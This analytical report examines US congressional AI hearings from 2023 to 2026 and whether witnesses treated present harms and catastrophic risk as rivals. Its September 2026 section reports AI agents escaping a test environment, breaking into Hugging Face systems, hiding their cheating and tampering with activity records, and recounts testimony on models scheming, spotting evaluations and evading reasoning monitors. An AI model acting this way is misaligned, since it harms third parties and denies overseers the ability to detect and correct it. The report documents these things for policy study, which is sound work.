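The next day the majority published a summary, the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023). A party naturally promotes its own witnesses in a press release, but this one quoted Mądry, Schmidt and Crowder and did not mention the fourth witness, Hickok, at all.

### What outsiders cannot see

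A witness list omits the people whom staff considered and rejected, as well as those who declined, so it is hard to tell why a panel is unbalanced. The July 2023 hearing with Russell and Bengio, for instance, had no sceptic about catastrophic risk. Blumenthal, the chair, may not have wanted one. His staff may not have known whom to ask, or they may have asked several people who were busy that day. Only the first explanation would show that he was steering the debate.

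The influence of staff is just as hard to trace. A young aide who has read one professor's work, or a fellow paid by a private donor, may add a name to the list that the chair simply approves. Many witness lists omit which party invited each witness, so Hickok's label is helpful.

Academics who aren't invited to testify can put their views on the public record by submitting a written statement. Alice Marwick and Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society did this for a 2025 House Oversight hearing on the government's use of AI. *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee* argued that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had broken federal law by gaining access to sensitive data. Such a statement shows that its writers wanted the committee to hear them, but not whether they had asked to testify. Committee members also can't question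 a written statement as they could a witness.

The most direct evidence would be the committees' own files, including lists of candidates, interview notes, and letters between majority and minority staff. The public cannot request these files under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to Congress. Committee records normally stay closed for 20 years in the Senate and 30 in the House, and sensitive ones for longer, so most of the files on the 2023 hearings will not open until the 2040s and 2050s.

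Some of the gap could be filled sooner. Committees could mark every witness as a majority, minority or joint choice, which would cost them nothing. Researchers could interview former staff and survey AI academics about the invitations they had received and turned down. If sceptics of catastrophic risk had declined far more often than believers, their absence from a panel would be weaker evidence of the chair's preferences. But a survey would miss academics whom staff considered but never contacted, because they would not know they had been considered.

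## What happened when both kinds of witness sat on one panel?

The witnesses rarely argued with each other. Four panels between March 2023 and September 2026 included both people worried about discrimination, privacy or other present harms and people worried about catastrophe or national security. Members of Congress tended to ask witnesses about their own subjects, and the witnesses recommended many of the same measures, especially outside testing and more openness from companies. The clearest disagreement, in March 2023, was over whether rules written for existing software would also work for far more capable systems.

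### March 2023: rights and security

The Senate Homeland Security Committee heard three witnesses on 8 March 2023. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer science professor at Brown University, had recently helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles. Alexandra Reeve Givens ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute that manages research centres for the Defense and Homeland Security departments.

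In his written statement, *Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian* (2023), the professor sorted the failures of AI systems by cause. Some systems draw the wrong conclusion from what they observe. One company's cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses. Others learn from data that their own output helped create. An algorithm repeatedly sent police to neighbourhoods they already visited often, even when crime was higher elsewhere, and the resulting arrests became data for its next predictions. He told the senators that people can't tell when an algorithm is failing if nobody knows how it works. A doctor would be unable to tell if a faulty program for reading tissue scans had missed a cancer or sent a healthy patient for harmful treatment.

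Givens concentrated on hiring and public benefits. A Michigan system had wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent, and the state took money from their wages and bank accounts. *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) also describes a CV-screening tool that gave higher scores to people called Jared who had played lacrosse. Givens argued that employers who buy such a tool are also victims, because it does not find them good staff. She wanted repeated audits of the software wherever it is used, since one vendor may sell the same product to many companies with different applicants.

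Matheny talked about the misuse of AI to create new cyber weapons, disinformation and engineered pathogens. He told Senator Maggie Hassan that language models able to write code might give many more people the hacking abilities that only governments then had. His eight recommendations included tracking the most powerful computing hardware and spending more on defence against biological attack. Neither he nor anyone else on the panel argued that AI might escape human control.

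According to the committee's printed record, five Democrats and one independent, Kyrsten Sinema, asked all the questions. They mostly asked different witnesses about different subjects. Hassan asked Matheny four questions in a row, on cybersecurity, intelligence and coordination between agencies, before asking the other two witnesses about jobs. Gary Peters, the chairman, asked Venkatasubramanian how bias gets into a system and asked Matheny about weapons. The witnesses kept to the same subjects. Venkatasubramanian passed a question to Matheny when Jacky Rosen asked him how AI could detect malicious software.

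This arrangement gave senators informed answers but left at least one conflict unexamined. Matheny said the potential for misuse was a reason to be especially cautious about releasing large language models as open source. Richard Blumenthal replied that his child-safety bill aimed to increase transparency and that open sourcing was one way to do that. Openness helps both people inspecting a model for bias and people who want to misuse it. Nobody on the panel discussed this conflict before Peters called on the next senator.

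Republicans asked no questions because of a dispute over a fourth witness. Ron Johnson, standing in as the senior Republican, wanted Jordan Peterson, a psychologist and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, to testify by video. Peters said his staff had begun planning a month earlier and had received Peterson's name at 8 p.m. on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. He said every witness had to appear in person and be interviewed by both parties' staff, and that Peterson could testify at a later hearing on those terms. Johnson said that the majority should not vet the minority's witness, and that no Republicans would attend.

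He read parts of Peterson's statement aloud before he left. Peterson warned about cameras and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), and said that AI combined with surveillance could lead to "a tyranny so comprehensive that we can barely imagine it". Peterson described a present harm growing into something close to a catastrophe, and none of the three witnesses in the room made that connection so directly.

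Peters tried to connect the two concerns himself with his last question, asking all three witnesses how dangerous artificial general intelligence was and how soon it might come. Givens left the date to others but said the technology would raise many existing problems in "supercharged" form, so Congress should act now to get the fundamentals right. Venkatasubramanian agreed and added, "AGI does not keep me up at night." He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine learning system, whether or not the system was advanced. He expected safeguards against existing harms to adjust as the technology improved. Matheny said he did not know, but he named steps that would help whether the technology arrived early or late, including outside audits and control over where large amounts of computing power went.

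Venkatasubramanian's argument works well for errors. A rule that requires a court to test its sentencing software against real outcomes is just as useful if the next version is built differently. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because it assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. That is true of a CV-screening tool, which does not recognise an auditor. But by September 2026 two witnesses had told the same committee that advanced models increasingly recognised tests and might hide what they would otherwise do. Testing was still necessary, but the rules he had in mind would have needed much more than adjustment.

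His written statement was also firmer than his spoken one. He wrote that AI was not, "as some would have us believe, about to bring about the downfall of humanity". Read strictly, that is a claim about the near future, and it has held, but it does not rule out a later danger.

### June 2023: two concerns in one opening statement

Matheny testified again on 22 June, before the House Science Committee. The other witnesses were Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard; Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face; and Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist at Lux Capital.

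Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, listed misinformation, discrimination, cybersecurity, and longer-term economic and security risks in her opening statement, and added that some people saw an existential risk to society. She did not ask the committee to choose between these dangers. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, had called the hearing to discuss innovation and the national interest, so neither discrimination nor extinction was its main subject.

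Chowdhury came closest to testifying about present harms. She compared safeguards to the brakes on a car, which let people drive faster because they know they can stop. She wanted independent researchers to have access to companies' models, and she wanted legal protection for people who probe those models for faults. Buolamwini had asked Congress for similar protection in 2019 so that researchers could test software for bias. Chowdhury's request would have covered a much wider range of faults, since outsiders with access to a model can test it for dangerous knowledge of chemistry as well as for bias.

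Matheny also wanted better ways to evaluate systems before release, but he treated this as a research problem for the government to fund, along with safety controls built into AI chips. Murdick, the other academic on the panel, put more weight on a trained workforce and public understanding of AI.

Delangue presented the side of the argument that the Senate had passed over in March. He said that open science and open source let outsiders examine systems and kept power from collecting in a few firms. Farshchi, an investor in new companies, also worried about a market controlled by a few large firms. Matheny's worry about misuse is a reason against open release, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The two positions are hard to reconcile for the most capable models. For a small program that screens loan applications, the security objection mostly disappears,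 so the case for openness is stronger.

### September 2024: four people from inside the industry

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee invited AI company insiders. Margaret Mitchell, now at Hugging Face, had co-led an AI ethics team at Google with Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*. Mitchell was among the researchers who had complained about the May 2023 panel. David Evan Harris had worked on elections and responsible AI at Meta before joining the University of California, Berkeley. Helen Toner, of Georgetown, had sat on OpenAI's board and voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. William Saunders had been a researcher at OpenAI for three years.

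Toner said the public misunderstood how seriously the companies took artificial general intelligence. She said many people inside them expected to build it within 10 or 20 years, some within one to three, and some thought it could lead to human extinction. Her testimony is good evidence of what insiders believed in 2024, but weaker evidence that they were right, since people who join such companies are more likely than others to expect success.

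Saunders gave more specific evidence, saying that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He thought artificial general intelligence might be only three years away, in September 2027, and said that nobody knew how to make such systems safe and control them.

Mitchell studied how data affects what a model produces and how people are likely to use or misuse the model. She had helped devise model cards, short documents that report what a model is for and how well it performs on different groups of people. She said technology companies gave their staff too little reason to do such work. Harris drew on his years at Meta to argue that voluntary self-regulation did not work.

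The witnesses shared a complaint about incentives. A company that wants to release a product quickly may skip checks for bias and, for the same reason, checks for whether the product helps with biological weapons. Each witness had seen some part of this firsthand. Toner and Saunders both wanted protection for employees who report dangers, which would also protect a colleague of Mitchell's who reported a discriminatory product. Toner also asked for transparency requirements, independent audits, research into measuring AI, more technical expertise in government and clear rules on liability.

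Toner feared a larger catastrophe than Harris did, but she proposed lighter rules and did not ask for licences. Harris supported a framework from Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that combined licensing with liability for companies. The panel's disagreement over how far the government should go therefore did not match the division between the present-harms witnesses and the others.

Open models were another possible source of conflict, even between Harris and Mitchell, who were both mainly present-harms witnesses that day. Harris had argued in a magazine article that January that open-source AI was uniquely dangerous, while Mitchell's employer existed largely to distribute it.

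### September 2026: a lawyer among the safety researchers

The fourth panel met because of an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Many copies of the models had been running as agents. Hawley, a Republican who now chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, held the hearing on "rogue" AI on 30 September.

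Chris Painter, the president of METR, supplied most of the facts. He wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done. The hearing centred on his account of hundreds of agents working together and hiding their cheating. Liu reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and Painter called the break-in an offshoot of a "much more ambitious goal" that they had pursued.

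Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, added that the models had gone through some training to make them follow their makers' intentions, and apparently had reasonable scores on tests of whether they did. He also complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, and had six days on OpenAI's premises to do it. If he was right, the Senate was hearing a careful account of one incident without knowing how typical it was.

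OpenAI was not there to respond. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Hawley had already sent Altman 16 questions about the attack, with answers due the day after the hearing. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), a company spokesperson said that Altman had received his invitation only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that OpenAI had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

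Paul Ohm, who teaches law at Georgetown, was the only university professor on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's list of five witnesses. In July 2023, computer science professors had explained to senators how AI might escape control. At this hearing, researchers at METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project did that, and Ohm's job was to say who should pay. The fifth witness was Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from cyberattacks.

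### From accountability to loss of control

Liability was already a familiar remedy for present harms. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT, and patients were suing insurers for allegedly using AI to deny care, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Ohm applied the same body of law to AI agents that attack without being told to.

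Ohm said victims could already bring several kinds of claim. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A product-liability claim usually concerns a defect in the product or its design. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. But he told Liu that the courts would produce many confusing decisions along the way and that a clear statute would be better.

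Ohm wanted strict liability for the gravest harms, which would make the company that chose to build or run a system pay for harm even when nobody could have predicted it. Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's computers during a test, and a patient dies. In a negligence case, the developer could argue that it had followed the industry's normal precautions and that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. This defence would be stronger the more unusual the behaviour was. Under strict liability, the family would have to prove that the agent caused the death, but not that the developer had been careless.

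He had reason to ask Congress for strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts were generally unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law.

LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* gives the fullest list of Ohm's proposals. He suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. The Act already allows some civil suits, but the claimant must show that somebody broke it, and its main offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent breaks in on its own. Buolamwini had complained in 2019 that the same law could apply to researchers who tested companies' software, while Ohm's concern was that it might not apply to the companies. Ohm also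 asked for a comprehensive privacy law, a proposal that would have suited any of the earlier hearings on present harms.

Hawley made the case more plainly, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". He and the Democrat Chris Murphy were preparing a bill on the subject. LaCasse reported that Hawley was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about the cyberattacks. A large part of liability's appeal is that a senator can think a company should pay for a hospital it has shut down without having a view on extinction.

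Liability offers only limited protection against loss of control, though, because it relies on a company's fear of having to pay later. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it has too little to fear if it could cause more damage than it is worth. After the worst outcome that Russell and Bengio had described, nobody would be left to sue. Liability also requires somebody to discover what happened and trace it to the right developer. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public, and the agents in July had tried to interfere with the records of their own activity.

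A court order can sometimes take effect sooner. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident. It asked for an injunction to stop the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. Liu reported that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

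### What the other witnesses wanted

Kokotajlo and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research were more interested in catching a dangerous system before it did harm. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) defined scheming as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals while hiding their capabilities and intentions. He compared it to an employee who seems helpful while working against the company. To show how fast capabilities were growing, he said that when Anthropic's Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

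Kokotajlo gave three reasons why such deception would become harder to detect. Models are increasingly able to detect when they are being evaluated. Their written reasoning, which researchers have used to follow what the models are doing, is becoming less informative. And models are getting so good at hacking that they might alter the evidence. Hobbhahn told Senator Ruben Gallego that researchers had no reliable way to monitor reasoning that people could not read. Researchers could train another model to translate it, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

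Hobbhahn's main remedy was "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers would have the same access as employees and would test a model throughout its development. Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how they divide computing power between making AI more capable and keeping it under control. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spent about half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested lowering that share to a figure such as 10% to slow the companies down. The rest could go to safety research and to products, which would become cheaper.

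Gaudette described people using AI as a weapon, a danger much closer to the one Matheny described in 2023. An attacker had used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" rather than producing new kinds of attack on industrial equipment. Many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks. Liability for AI developers would do little to help them on the day of an attack, and Gaudette asked for better information sharing and a clear federal contact.

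Reporters covering the hearing recorded no clash between these witnesses. The senators disagreed with one another, mostly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters, now the full committee's senior Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which had severely restricted the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. Kokotajlo answered that slowing the leading American companies could slow China's progress too.

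Other exchanges were about enforcement. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Kim said Congress could not rely on voluntary promises. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about transparency and incident reporting, and also spoke about fraud and harm to children. Blumenthal promoted a bill to test advanced AI that, like Lofgren's opening statement, covered both present harms and catastrophic risk. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" included both loss of control and a significant erosion of civil liberties, Roll Call reported.

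### Where the agreement ended

| Panel | Mainly present harms | Mainly catastrophe or security | Common ground | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Venkatasubramanian, Givens | Matheny | Outside audits | Whether today's rules will fit more capable AI |
| June 2023 | Chowdhury | Matheny | Better evaluation of models | Open release of models |
| September 2024 | Mitchell, Harris | Toner, Saunders | Distrust of self-regulation | Licences or lighter rules |
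| September 2026 | None; Ohm brought accountability law | Painter, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo, Gaudette | Companies must answer for their agents | Whether to slow AI research |

Some form of audit came up on all four panels, but the witnesses meant different things by it. Givens wanted somebody to check hiring tools at the employer's office, after purchase, for unfair treatment of applicants, while Hobbhahn wanted somebody inside the laboratory to check, before release, whether a model was concealing its goals. A law that required the first kind of audit would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them, and a law that covered only the leading laboratories would miss small companies that sell hiring tools.

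Transparency has the same problem. Venkatasubramanian wanted people to know when an algorithm was making a decision about them and the reason for it. Knowing how much computing power OpenAI spends on research would not help a person who has lost unemployment benefits, and Kokotajlo would learn nothing about rogue agents from an explanation of one refused claim. A committee can put both duties in one bill, and no witness on these panels objected to that, but it has to write them separately and pay for inspectors with different skills.

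Incident reporting is easier for the two kinds of witness to share. In March 2023 Venkatasubramanian asked for mandatory reporting on tests, harms and safeguards, and noted that journalists, advocates and researchers had uncovered all the failures he described. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Kim complained similarly that outsiders were learning about AI failures by luck or with a company's permission. One public register could list both a wrongful accusation of fraud and a break-in by an AI agent, if the law required companies to report both.

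Liability became more prominent over time. At the March 2023 hearing, Givens mentioned it mainly as a danger to businesses that bought bad software. In 2024, Toner and Harris both wanted Congress to address it, and by 2026 it was the chairman's main subject. It also required the least compromise between the two groups, since neither had to accept the other's forecast. Proposals that depended on a forecast, such as Kokotajlo's cut in computing power for AI research, had the least support from the senators. A company can pay for a wrongful denial of benefits after the fact, so someone who worries mainly about such cases has little reason to slow research down. But someone who thinks the first serious loss of control may be irreversible would want to prevent it, because there may be no chance to sue afterward.

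## Did witnesses present the two concerns as rivals or as one problem?

Witnesses did both, sometimes in the same statement. In the autumn of 2023 two professors told Congress that talk of extinction was distracting people from harm already under way. Yet some of the rules they wanted, such as clear responsibility for what AI systems do, would also help with more dangerous systems. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the main catastrophic-risk witnesses, treated present harms as part of the same problem. Experiments have since found little sign that reading about extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, but this may not apply to congressional committees, which have limited time for hearings.

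### The case that they are rivals

Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, testified at the House Science Committee's hearing *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) on 18 October 2023. In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, Bender (2023) called discussions of malevolent thinking machines "a deflection and a distraction". She argued that they deflected blame from the people who chose to build and use the technology onto the technology itself, and distracted from actual injuries by drawing attention to imaginary scenarios.

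She thought the fear came from a mistake about language. People who read a coherent text automatically imagine a writer who meant something by it. She said ChatGPT only produces one likely next word after another, so the reader supplies the meaning. She compared it to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers. If someone asks it what to have for lunch and it replies "Signs point to yes", the exchange makes no sense, so players learn to ask only yes-or-no questions.

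Her list of real harms included biased decisions in housing and criminal justice, surveillance of workers and migrants, and automated systems that cut people's social support. She also named AI's water and energy use and the replacement of skilled jobs with insecure gig work.

Bender's point about deflection has held up better than her account of the technology. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people had decided to run the test and chosen how to contain it, so there was still somebody to hold responsible. But the agents had done far more than produce text for a reader to interpret. Bender also described existential risk as the idea that AI might become sentient and turn on people. Russell had told senators in July 2023 that a machine doesn't need consciousness to pursue a harmful goal, and Bender didn't answer that version of the argument in her testimony.

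Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, spoke to the Senate Homeland Security Committee three weeks after Bender. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), she called much of the talk about existential risk "a dangerous distraction", but she left the phrase out of her spoken opening statement.

Vallor's argument was mainly about politics. In 2022 and 2023, she wrote, several AI companies had cut or abolished their teams working on ethics and the safety of existing products. Many then adopted the label "AI safety", and several sought government and charitable money to study the dangers of future models instead of bringing the old teams back. Their leaders also warned that regulation or liability would slow this work down. Vallor thought the companies were offering protection from a danger they themselves had described, and asking for freedom from accountability in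 return. She quoted John Locke's remark about people who guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe being devoured by lions.

This is the most concrete evidence that the two concerns are rivals, because it describes money and staff moving from one to the other. It doesn't show that fear of extinction caused the move. Technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff in those years and might have cut their ethics teams anyway.

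Vallor and Bender also meant different things by distraction. Bender meant that people were overlooking injuries from AI. Vallor meant that too, but she was also worried about climate change, nuclear instability and people's loss of confidence in governing themselves. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist on Vallor's panel, told senators that the emphasis on general intelligence "distracts" from more useful technology, according to Tech Policy Press. His example was AI that helps an electrician diagnose a rare fault. These are separate claims, so evidence against one does not refute the others.

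Senator Ron Johnson told Vallor that a few smart people were warning that AI might destroy humanity. She replied that AI would speed up existing trends such as economic inequality, and that regulation had made flying safer than driving. Johnson said that transport was completely different from something that learns and might become self-aware. Vallor later agreed that Congress could not copy its rules for aviation, but said that governments had invented new kinds of regulation before.

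Her written example was the steamboat, which the federal government began regulating in 1838, when experts often could not predict or explain the explosions. Getting the rules right took decades. The example is a good answer to anyone who says Congress must fully understand a technology before acting, but it is less reassuring about loss of control. Each steamboat explosion killed a limited number of people, and regulators could learn from it, whereas Bengio feared that people might get only a few attempts with AI.

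Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, gave the plainest statement of the rivalry view. She wrote it for the closed Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023, for which Bengio and Russell also wrote, rather than as hearing testimony. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, Haven (2023) said that hypothetical threats cannot be proved or disproved, so Congress should not make them its main concern. She argued that governments already had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons did when they acted against their spread, and she saw no equivalent for AI. She added that most Americans were concerned about issues such as AI in hiring and health care, and that legislators should respond to their constituents.

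One scenario that Haven classed as a thought experiment was a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AI agents have since found and exploited weaknesses in the computers of another organisation, Hugging Face. However, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and people were still able to stop the agents.

Senator Chuck Schumer opened that forum by asking each of the 17 participants to give their probabilities of doom and of hope in 30 seconds or less. Russell objected that doom was a decision to make rather than a probability to predict. Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (2023) discussed a report of the exchange. Bender said the exchange felt like a distraction, and that senators should be thinking about labour rights, privacy and what a company must test before it automates something. If everyone kept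 to Schumer's limit, the answers took less than nine minutes, so they left most of the day for other issues, unless the question set the tone for the rest of the discussion.

The strongest case for treating the two concerns as rivals doesn't assume bad faith. A member of Congress who spends five minutes asking about superintelligence cannot spend those minutes asking why a state wrongly accused people of fraud. The people accused are suffering now, so delay is certain to harm them. Companies also benefit when people describe their products as powerful enough to end the world, especially if the proposed rules apply only to future models, as they would have under Sam Altman's licensing plan.

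The distraction argument is weakest on cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into steps. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and political leaders to future systems. Those effects then distract people from present harms.

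Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction was the reason. They thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation, and that the extra money could pay for work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Readers can check the paper's reasoning without trusting the institute, but a lack of evidence for distraction from present harms does not prove that none occurred. Companies can also exploit fear of extinction without having created it.

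### The case that they are one problem

Haven also made a good case for treating the two concerns together. She argued that a duty to test AI systems and report the results would reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. Because researchers were able to test generative AI, they had learned that it might help create new poisons. If developers had to disclose their training data, they and policymakers could better judge what to leave out to keep a model from producing instructions for chemical weapons.

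She also wanted Congress to protect the option of not using AI where a system failed its tests. That would help someone denied housing by a faulty program, and she called it irreplaceable for people worried about existential threats. She did dispute the order of work, and wanted Congress to legislate against present harms first. She expected the same rules to provide protection later.

Bengio and Russell reached a similar position from the other direction. In July 2023 Bengio listed both biased loan software and loss of control as dangers. Russell's "red lines" covered both defaming real people and a system copying itself, and he used social media as an example of machines pursuing badly chosen objectives. His theory also applies to a benefits agency that tells its software to reduce payments, since the software may do so by rejecting honest claims. This is the same mistake as giving a superhuman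 machine the wrong goal, except that the agency can still switch its software off.

Margaret Hu, the third witness on Vallor's panel, wanted Congress to write laws in anticipation of harm rather than after it occurs. Her subject was constitutional rights, but Bengio and Russell had asked for the same thing when they wanted developers to prove a system safe before releasing it.

In *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, a late 2023 opinion article in The Hill, two supporters of this view, Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg, blamed congressional inaction on unproductive dialogue between the two camps. Bell was a Stanford student and activist who took part in the same Senate forum as Haven, and Rotenberg ran the Center for AI and Digital Policy. They said that Bengio and Russell increasingly recommended strategies for both kinds of danger. Although they rejected the idea that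 Congress had to choose between the two concerns, they agreed that they could compete, because they thought talk of catastrophe was needlessly overshadowing efforts to deal with existing harms.

Research on AI safety gives some support to the view that the two concerns are one problem. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer reviewed, gathered by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, data that are messy or unlike what a system has seen before. A program that handles such data badly may match a blurred photograph of a suspect to the wrong person today, and a more capable system with the same weakness might behave unpredictably in an unfamiliar situation. The review left out most unpublished papers and the online forums where researchers discuss extinction at length, so it probably overstates the field's concern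 with everyday faults.

Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes how the social and political effects of existing AI could worsen other existential risks. For example, AI-made disinformation could lead people to ignore health advice during a pandemic. The paper does not estimate how likely these mechanisms are.

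Vallor held a similar view. She thought many claims about AI and extinction were "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound", but she also wrote that people might use AI in ways that left society less able to manage climate, nuclear and biological dangers, so she declined to use her testimony to argue against "doomerism". She added that if AI was a grave existential risk, the worst response would be to believe that nobody could govern it. Russell and Bengio, who were asking the Senate for regulation, would probably have agreed.

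### Shared causes, different remedies

A third position is that the two dangers have common causes but that the same rules will not deal with both. In each case a company or agency runs a system that it does not fully understand, and no outsider can check it. But a family wrongly accused of benefits fraud needs someone to correct the decision and return its money, while an AI agent that has escaped from a test needs to be stopped.

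Vallor asked for assessments of a system's effect on basic rights before anyone uses it, independent audits throughout its life, and better ways for victims to challenge decisions and get compensation. She took her model for the assessments from the Netherlands, where a scandal over childcare benefits harmed thousands of innocent families and forced the government to resign in 2021. Bender also wanted recourse for people harmed by automated systems, along with more openness about training data. The table compares these and other remedies in the two cases.

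| Remedy | Family wrongly accused of fraud | AI agent that escapes from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Rights assessment before use | Could expose the fault before the system starts | Little help, because the agent escapes before anyone puts it to use |
| Independent audit | Can compare the system's accusations with the facts | Helps if auditors can enter the laboratory and the agent does not hide what it can do |
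| Disclosure of training data | May explain why the system accuses some groups more often | May show what dangerous knowledge the agent has |
| Appeal and compensation | Corrects the decision and returns the money | Pays for limited damage afterwards |
| Shut-off mechanism | Prevents more accusations but repays nobody | Works if the agent has not copied itself elsewhere |

No witness set out this third position in full, but Bengio's proposals fit it. His threshold based on computing power would miss the biased loan software on his own list of dangers. Scoring loan applications takes very little computing power, so that software would need a separate rule.

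Reducing one harm can also worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that some methods for reducing toxic language made a model's predictions more biased against marginalised groups. A law that rewarded companies only for filtering out dangerous text could therefore increase discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to hold someone accountable for harm, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems technically reliable.

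This position is the easiest to defend on the evidence, but it requires more of legislators. Under the rivalry view, a committee knows which concern to put first, and under the joint view, one good law would do much to address both. If the remedies differ, Congress has to address each concern separately, and the shortage of time that worried Bender and Haven becomes a practical problem even if nobody is trying to distract anyone.

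### Does reading about extinction distract the public?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

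Some participants were assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how great their impact would be.

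The headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true of the public, the headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table compares people who read them with the control group.

| Judgement about immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
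|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be great (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42, the one result that supports the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance. The drop did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one of each kind. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about discrimination or job losses.

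These survey results are much weaker evidence about Congress. A survey participant can rate every danger on the list highly, but a committee chair with one free morning has to choose a subject. A senator who worries about both dangers may still schedule the hearing that will attract more press coverage. The participants also read five headlines once, while members of Congress hear from lobbyists, staff and constituents for years.

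*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments count against a simple claim that individuals are distracted, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as unknown. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The claim about institutions matters most for hearings, and a survey of the public cannot test it.

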